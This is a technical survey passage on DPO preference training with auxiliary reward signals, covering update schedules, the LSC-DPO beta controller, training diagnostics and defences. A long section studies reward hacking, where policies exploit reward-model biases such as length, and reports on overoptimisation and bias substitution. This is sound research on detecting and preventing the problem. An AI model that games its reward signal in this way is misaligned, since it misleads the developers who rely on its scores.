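An auxiliary signal can also change while the policy is learning from it. No published experiment seems to compare the main update schedules on the same signal, so the table is based on how the losses work.

| Schedule | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen auxiliary model | The policy can't alter the signal | Scores become less reliable if the policy writes new answers |
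| Live signal with a stop-gradient | The policy can't lower the loss by distorting the signal | The target moves with the policy and may reinforce its mistakes |
| Alternating updates | Neither model has to follow a target that moves at every step | Extra training steps, and new labels if the signal is to improve |
| Joint updates | The signal doesn't lag behind the policy | The loss doesn't determine which model learns the preference |

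Freezing the labeller is the safest choice for a fixed set of pairs, because the answers never change and their scores can't go out of date. With fresh samples, a frozen labeller can become inaccurate, and D2PO's sometimes fell to chance accuracy.

A stop-gradient prevents gradients from flowing through the signal, but the signal still changes as the policy changes. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) uses a stop-gradient cautiously. Its method, which shares the name DPOP with another method, penalises the reference model's most likely answer, but only while the policy gives the rejected answer a higher probability than the preferred one. The stop-gradient keeps training from changing the penalty's weight directly. In one version, the weight shrinks to zero as the policy gets closer to ranking the preferred answer first. In another, the weight is constant, so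 the penalty can switch on and off when the two answers have nearly equal probabilities.

Alternating updates don't solve the identifiability problem if the policy and the correction learn from the same labels. Suppose judges prefer A 75% of the time and the correction trains first. It can fit the full log-odds of 1.10 by itself, and then the policy's average gradient is zero, so the policy learns nothing. If the policy trains first, the correction has nothing left to learn. Joint updates divide the preference between the two according to their learning rates and sensitivity, which is why AuxDPO needs its constraint. Alternation helps when the auxiliary model has its own labels, as in D2PO.

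### Controlling the gradient weight directly

LSC-DPO adjusts β to keep the gradient weight near a target. Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, call σ(−m) the learning signal and update β after each batch by

β_new = β · exp(−η · (m̄ − t)),

where m̄ is the batch's average implicit margin, t is the target margin and η sets the speed of adjustment. Their main target is 0.4, which corresponds to a weight of 0.40. If β = 0.01 and the average log-ratio gap is 60, m̄ is 0.6, so the rule lowers β. At the same gap, it would settle at 0.0067. β-DPO does the opposite and raises β when a batch's margin is above its running average.

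For a constant positive gap, small deviations shrink over time if η · t lies between 0 and 2. With t = 0.4, η must be below 5. In the experiments, the weight fluctuated widely at η = 5 and failed to follow the target at η = 8. If η is too small, the controller responds too slowly to a changing gap. When the gap grows by 1% per step, the margin settles 25% above its target at η = 0.1, but only 2.5% above it at η = 1. The rule also needs a positive average gap, because a negative one would make β grow without limit. Qu and colleagues therefore start using the rule only after the weight has fallen to a set level.

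The experiments used two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3 and Qwen3, trained on UltraFeedback with no auxiliary data. The length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 19.2% with DPO to 22.7% with the controller for Llama 3, and from 17.2% to 22.1% for Qwen3. Fixed schedules with the same starting and final β reached only 19.1 to 20.3% on Llama 3, so lowering β alone doesn't explain the gain. The average gradient norm after the controller switched on was 73, compared with 90 for DPO.

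LSC-DPO was also less sensitive than DPO to the initial β. Raising β from 0.01 to 0.8 cut DPO's win rate from 19.2% to 6.6% and LSC-DPO's from 22.7% to 15.2%. Adjusting the target to make up for weak updates early in training raised LSC-DPO's win rate at β = 0.8 to 19.7%.

The choice of benchmark leaves some doubt about the results. Qu and colleagues left out Arena-Hard because its original judge is no longer available. When they retested an earlier study's models with GPT-4.1 as the judge, supervised fine-tuning scored 26.4%, DPO 16.3% and SimPO 20.1%. Those models didn't include LSC-DPO, but the reversal shows that the ranking of preference methods can depend heavily on the test.

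An offset would require a change to the controller. If the average offset is −2 and the controller holds m̄ at 0.4, the typical weight is 0.83, not 0.40. Holding m̄ + c at 0.4 instead would fix this by raising m̄ to 2.4. But with an average offset of +2, m̄ would have to be −1.6, which is impossible when β and the gap are both positive, so the offsets must be scaled first.

### What to log

The loss is a poor indicator of all these failures. Two of Kruzhilov's UltraFeedback runs, with different β and learning rates, had nearly identical validation losses, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of about 3 and their AlpacaEval 2 win rates by about 14 percentage points. An offset makes the loss even less reliable because it changes the loss at a given m. At m = 0, the loss is 0.69 without an offset and 0.13 with an offset of +2.

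| Quantity | Warning sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of preferred and rejected answers, separately | Both fall | Likelihood displacement |
| Log-probability of the policy's most likely answer | It rises while both of the others fall | Squeezing |
| Margin m and offset c, separately | The offset grows and the margin doesn't | The correction is learning in the policy's place |
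| Gradient weight σ(−(m + c)) for each pair | Many values near 0 or 1 from the start | Scale mismatch |
| KL divergence per token | It climbs while the loss is flat | Too much drift from the reference model |
| Gradient norm before clipping | It stays near zero, or jumps | β too small for the optimiser, or unstable updates |
| β, if a controller sets it | Large swings | Adjustment too fast |

Developers need to track these quantities throughout the run. In a test on models that process images and text, *ACPO* (2026) found that the implicit reward of preferred answers rose at first under DPO, then declined markedly after step 1,000. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that training can disproportionately suppress text that is already improbable, which is a reason to look at the least probable answers as well as the average. Averages can also completely hide a scale mismatch. If half of the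 pairs in a batch have an offset of +8 and half an offset of −8, the average gradient weight at the start is 0.50, the same as in DPO.

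## How the auxiliary signal gets exploited

A numerically stable run can still train a policy to earn high scores without writing better answers. This reward hacking is easiest to understand in reinforcement learning, where a reward model keeps scoring the policy's new answers, so any kind of answer that it overrates becomes more common. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to compression. A reward model reduces many qualities to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can receive the same score.

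Most of the methods described so far lack this loop. The reward model scores a fixed set of answers, usually before training starts, so the policy can't search for its errors. Training can still go wrong in three ways:

- Copied errors: the reward model misjudges answers in the training pairs, and the loss passes the mistake on to the policy.
- Uncovered answers: the pairs don't determine how probable all other answers should be, and training can shift probability to bad ones.
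- Repeated scoring: developers sample new answers from the trained policy, score them with the same reward model and train again, which restores the loop.

### A reward model that overrates length

Suppose a frozen reward model scores long answers 0.5 too high. Unbiased judges split evenly between a long and a short answer of equal quality, so the 0.5 difference in their scores is error. MODPO subtracts this difference from the margin, so its loss is lowest at a margin of 0.5 in favour of the long answer. The printed DPO-F+ formula adds the difference, so its loss is lowest at a margin of 0.5 in favour of the short answer. At β = 0.1, the policy's odds of producing the long answer rather than the short one become 148 times the reference model's under MODPO and 1/148 of them under the printed DPO-F+ formula.

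The judges may have the same bias, which is likely if the reward model learned from their choices. The table compares the two situations.

| Loss | Best margin for the long answer, unbiased judges | Best margin, judges who also overrate length by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.5 |
| Score difference subtracted | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Score difference added | −0.5 | 0 |
| Distillation | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Subtracting the score difference from the margin counts a shared bias twice, while adding it to the margin cancels the bias. Length-regularised DPO relies on this cancellation, adding a fixed multiple of the length difference without using a learned model. Adding a full reward model's score would also remove everything the score gets right, so adding is suitable only when the score measures only the bias.

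When each pair has a single label, no finite margin is best, but the sign of the score difference still affects training through the gradient weights. If the difference is subtracted, pairs where the long answer won start with a weight of 0.62 and pairs where it lost start with 0.38. Adding the difference swaps the two weights.

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which DPO comes to rely on an irrelevant feature, such as length, even with unlimited data of the same kind. Preferred answers may have more of the feature on average, or the feature may correlate with one that matters, as when longer answers are also more complete. Neither would cause lasting harm if judges ignored length and followed the Bradley-Terry model, and if the policy could represent their preferences exactly, because the best fit would then give length no weight. Real judges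 and policies rarely meet these conditions.

### How quality rises and falls with drift

To detect reward hacking, researchers plot the quality of a policy's answers against its distance from the reference model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, did this for reinforcement learning without human judges. A fixed "gold" reward model played the part of the humans and labelled the data for a second, imperfect reward model. They trained policies on the second model's scores and tracked the gold score, whose gain followed the curve

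R(d) = d · (a − b · log d), where d = √KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

and a and b are fitted constants. The gain peaks where log d = a/b − 1. According to the formula, it is back to zero at 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) carried out the first systematic study of this pattern in DPO and related methods. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC; SLiC's loss is max(0, 1 − m). They tried seven values of β for each method and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

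With all three losses, the win rate rose with d and then fell. Policies with the loosest constraints peaked after about a quarter of an epoch, then got worse as they drifted further. The smallest model drifted furthest and began to decline almost immediately. IPO was less prone to the decline, and the largest model trained with IPO declined little or not at all. The formula from reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the results support a rise and fall in win rate but don't favour this formula over the quadratic in d.

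For a given model size, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly was clearly related to the win rate, so these usual training statistics could not be used to detect a decline. The win rate at first rose as preferred answers lost probability, so this likelihood displacement is not by itself a sign of decline.

Rafailov and colleagues also measured how well an answer's length predicted its implicit reward on new prompts. Length was a stronger predictor in smaller models and under tighter KL constraints, which suggests that a policy relies on the simplest features when it has little capacity or must stay close to the reference model. A length penalty changed the trade-off between win rate and drift but didn't stop the decline, and may have made it worse, so the policies must have been exploiting other features too.

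These policies had no auxiliary signal, so the decline came from the preference loss and its data. The closest equivalent for a method with a signal is the ODPO plot by Amini and colleagues. It couldn't have revealed exploitation, because the same classifier was used to set the offsets and measure the reward.

### Answers that no pair covers

The loss on a pair of answers does not determine the probabilities of the other answers. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference model gives them probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, and the data contain one comparison, in which a beat b. The DPO loss is lowest whenever b has zero probability, even if c, the worst answer, has a probability of 50%.

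Even a perfect reward model would not help if developers used it to score only a and b, because the harm in this case comes from what they left unscored.

Rafailov and colleagues checked whether training moves towards such solutions. They trained a small recurrent network on a single preference pair, in a toy task with three actions at each step. DPO, IPO and SLiC all made the sequences in the pair less likely and moved substantial probability to sequences outside it. IPO's margin has a finite target, as in distillation, so a finite target doesn't prevent this shift.

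Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, identify two warning signs in the probabilities of the k most likely next tokens. Their entropy falls when the policy concentrates on fewer of them, and their combined probability falls when less likely tokens gain probability. Both signs predicted worse performance, and developers can measure them without a judge.

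### Scoring new answers again and again

When developers use a reward model to choose the best of several new answers from the policy, they also select for the reward model's errors. Suppose the policy writes four equally good answers and the reward model's random errors have a standard deviation of 1. The answer with the highest score is then overrated by 1.03 on average. Random errors partly cancel over many prompts, but an error tied to a feature such as length pushes the policy in the same direction every time.

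Such errors add up over several rounds of training if each round's policy becomes the next reference model, as in the offline RPO rounds for Nemotron-4. Each round then adds another 0.5 to the long answer's target margin, which would stay at 0.5 if the original reference model were kept. After three rounds at β = 0.1, the odds of the long answer are about 3.3 million times the original, the same as after one round at a third of the β. The true reward adds up too, but the policy also moves towards answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are least reliable. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, online training with a learned reward model led to reward hacking.

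Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that keeping a policy closer to its reference model during DPO made later reward exploitation worse. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO on UltraFeedback at β = 0.31, 1.0 and 2.38, where a higher β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Next, they used reinforcement learning on GSM8K mathematics problems, with rewards from three small reward models trained on UltraFeedback. They measured damage by adding up how far the reward models' score exceeded the share of correct answers, with both scaled relative to their starting values. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8 respectively.

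The evidence for a paradox is weak. Three results fall into increasing order by chance one time in six. β also set the strength of the KL penalty in the second stage, so the runs differed in more than their DPO training. The measure is also unstable when the starting value is near zero, because it divides by that value plus a constant of about 10⁻⁷. In the low-β run the gap reached −3 million, probably because the policy solved none of the problems in its first batch. Any later success would then count as a huge improvement, and since the measure ignores negative gaps, the measured damage for this run would be low regardless of the reward models' effect.

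The evidence doesn't support the proposed mechanism either. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high β reduces the variety of a policy's answers, but all three policies had nearly the same entropy, between 0.81 and 0.82, and their proof of the claim derives that entropy rises with β. The experiment also used a policy gradient in the second stage rather than repeated rounds of DPO. Its results are a reason to test policies again after each stage, but they don't justify lowering β.

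### When correcting one bias strengthens another

A developer who finds that a reward model overrates long answers can subtract a length penalty from its scores. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this can make a different bias worse. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using rewards from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. The table compares no penalty with the strongest one, each averaged over four runs. AUROC measures how well the policy's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

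| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of that confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have thought the correction had worked. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the level of the untrained model, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that it discouraged hedging, which adds words and which reward models tend to score poorly. Some of the accuracy may have been lost simply because short answers leave less room to work something out.

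A linear example from the same paper shows how this can happen. In it, the reward model overrates length by 0.5 per standard deviation, and length and confidence have a correlation of −0.3 in the reference model's answers, so rewarding length also lowers confidence. Removing the length term at β = 0.1 then raises average confidence by 0.3 × 0.5/0.1, or 1.5 standard deviations, even though the reward model's weight on confidence hasn't changed. If length also has a correlation of 0.2 with a quality worth 1 point of true reward per standard deviation, removing the length term lowers the average true reward by 1 point.

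The outcome depends on correlations in the reference model's answers, which may differ from those in a fixed test set. Lamparth and colleagues proved that a correction with identical test-set results can succeed with one reference model and fail with another, even if the testers know the true reward of every answer. Testing the policies' own answers before and after the correction distinguishes these cases if the testers measure the true reward and all the relevant biases. Lamparth and colleagues also extended the framework to implicit rewards, so it covers DPO, but their training experiment used only reinforcement learning. The linear example carries over to a subtracted score because the best policy has the same form as in RLHF.

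They also retested a published length correction on five reward models. On AlpacaEval, it cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models then favoured short answers, three of them with a bias larger than the original one. The second result is the relevant one for an auxiliary signal, because DPO only compares answers to the same prompt. None of the 30 published corrections in their survey came with enough evidence to rule out a substitution.

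### What the defences cover

The table sets five defences against the three problems. The last column gives the training method in which researchers tested each one.

| Defence | Copied errors | Uncovered answers | Repeated scoring | Tested with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | No protection | Limits the drift | No protection | Plain DPO |
| Supervised loss | No protection | Holds probability on chosen answers | Can imitate overrated answers | Plain DPO |
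| Causal regularisation | Reduces biases that developers name | No protection | Leaves other biases in place | Reward models with PPO |
| Tied pairs | Reduce biases that developers name | No protection | Need renewal as answers change | Plain DPO |
| New judgements | Can reveal them | Can reveal them | Keep the reward model up to date | DPO with a learned labeller (D2PO) |

Importance sampling starts from a weakness in how DPO limits drift. For small margins, the DPO loss is about 0.69 − m/2 + m²/8. The m² term holds the margin back, but it acts as a KL penalty only if the answers come from the current policy. With fixed answers, it gradually stops doing so as the policy moves away. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, therefore multiply each pair's loss by

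w = [π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] · [π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)].

The weight starts at 1. If the log-probabilities of the two answers fall by 5 and 20, the weight drops to e^(−25), or about 10⁻¹¹, and the pair stops affecting training. This halts the drift but doesn't restore probability that has already moved. The weight needs a stop-gradient because training could otherwise lower the loss by making both answers less probable. It also needs a cap so that a few pairs don't dominate training. The printed formula sets a minimum instead, apparently by mistake.

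In a test on Reddit summaries with a gold reward model and β = 0.01, most methods peaked after 30 to 40% of the data and then declined. Importance sampling levelled off at a √KL of about 5.5 and had the highest average win rate. The next table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B on other tasks. The first two columns give win rates against the preferred answers in Anthropic's HH dataset, judged by a trained reward model and by GPT-4. χPO is a DPO variant with a stronger penalty on drift.

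| Method | HH, reward model | HH, GPT-4 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 71.1% | 5.8% |
| DPO with supervised loss | 81.5% | 66.5% | 5.8% |
| Length-regularised DPO | 83.9% | 58.0% | 3.7% |
| χPO | 81.3% | 67.2% | 6.9% |
| DPO with importance sampling | 84.6% | 74.0% | 6.3% |

The weight depends only on probabilities, so it would not correct wrong scores from an auxiliary signal. It would also be close to 1 for answers freshly sampled from the policy, so it would offer no protection when developers score them.

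The supervised loss has a theoretical justification as a form of pessimism. Liu and colleagues look for the policy that does best under the least favourable reward function r, by solving

max over π, min over r of η · [average r over the policy's answers − average r over baseline answers − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)] + L(r).

L(r) is the usual loss of r on the preference pairs, and η sets the degree of pessimism. The term in brackets lowers the reward of the policy's answers wherever the pairs don't require it to be high. Under certain conditions the order of max and min makes no difference. For a given r, the best policy is then π_r from the DPO derivation, and the bracket becomes the average of β log Z(x) − r(x, y₀) over baseline answers y₀. By the same derivation, this equals −β log(π_r(y₀|x)/π_ref(y₀|x)). The whole problem reduces to minimising

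L_DPO − η · β · log π_θ(y₀|x),

which is DPO plus supervised training on the baseline answers, usually the preferred ones. In the example with a, b and c, the extra term moves all the probability to a.

Liu and colleagues proved that the resulting policy's shortfall against any policy whose answers the data cover well shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of pairs. The constant includes a factor of (1 + e^R)², where R is the largest possible reward. For R = 5, this factor is about 22,000. The proof also assumes that judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, so it doesn't cover biased labels. If a developer adds a frozen score to this loss, the same algebra treats the score as known and applies the pessimism only to the rest of the reward. Handling errors in the score would require something like the pessimistic distillation of Fisch and colleagues, which allows for several reward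 models.

The experimental results conflict. Liu and colleagues report higher scores than DPO on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2 in two training set-ups. Nguyen and colleagues found that adding the supervised loss didn't prevent the decline at β = 0.01, and that it lowered the GPT-4 win rate on HH.

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) apply causal regularisation to the reward model itself. They sort answers into bins by length or another irrelevant feature, then add a penalty that grows as the bins' score distributions diverge. A second version applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers. For one test, they added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. After PPO with an ordinary reward model, the policy used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers on 92.7% of test prompts. The penalty reduced this to 62.6%,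 and the second version reduced it to 19.8%. The user's suggestion was always correct in these prompts, so the test measured reliance on a phrase, not agreement with false claims.

The penalty can also remove useful information. On film reviews that mention music, the second version cut the measured bias from 13.5 to 2.9 but lowered accuracy from 74% to 56%. Like the correction that Lamparth and colleagues retested, the penalty compares scores across prompts, so it could leave a length bias among answers to the same prompt. Using a corrected score in a DPO offset would still leave the bias in the labels. In the length example with biased judges, subtracting a corrected score lowers the best margin from 1.0 to 0.5, not to 0. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) proposes separating relevant from irrelevant factors inside the reward model, also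 for RLHF.

Moya and colleagues instead change the data by adding ties, pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the irrelevant feature, and letting each answer win half the time. In plain DPO, the loss on a tie is lowest when the margin m is zero, and its gradient with respect to m is proportional to tanh(m/2), so ties that the policy already treats as equal have no effect. Selecting the ties with the largest margins reduced bias about as much as random selection did, but with fewer ties. However, if the loss subtracts a reward model's score, the policy learns exactly that score from a pair with random labels, as in MODPO. A tie between a long and a short answer would then train in the bias of 0.5, so developers would have to switch off the offset on ties.

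Collecting new judgements of the policy's own answers, as in D2PO, is the only defence here that researchers have tested with a learned signal inside DPO training. Held-out preference pairs are a poor substitute because they contain other models' answers rather than the policy's current ones. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the policy's answers alongside their correctness, with at least two different reference models.

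The evaluator also has to be independent of the training signal. On HH, the reward model rated length-regularised DPO 2 points above DPO, while GPT-4 rated it 13 points below. People can have the same bias towards long answers as a reward model, so a human evaluation should include comparisons between answers of similar length.
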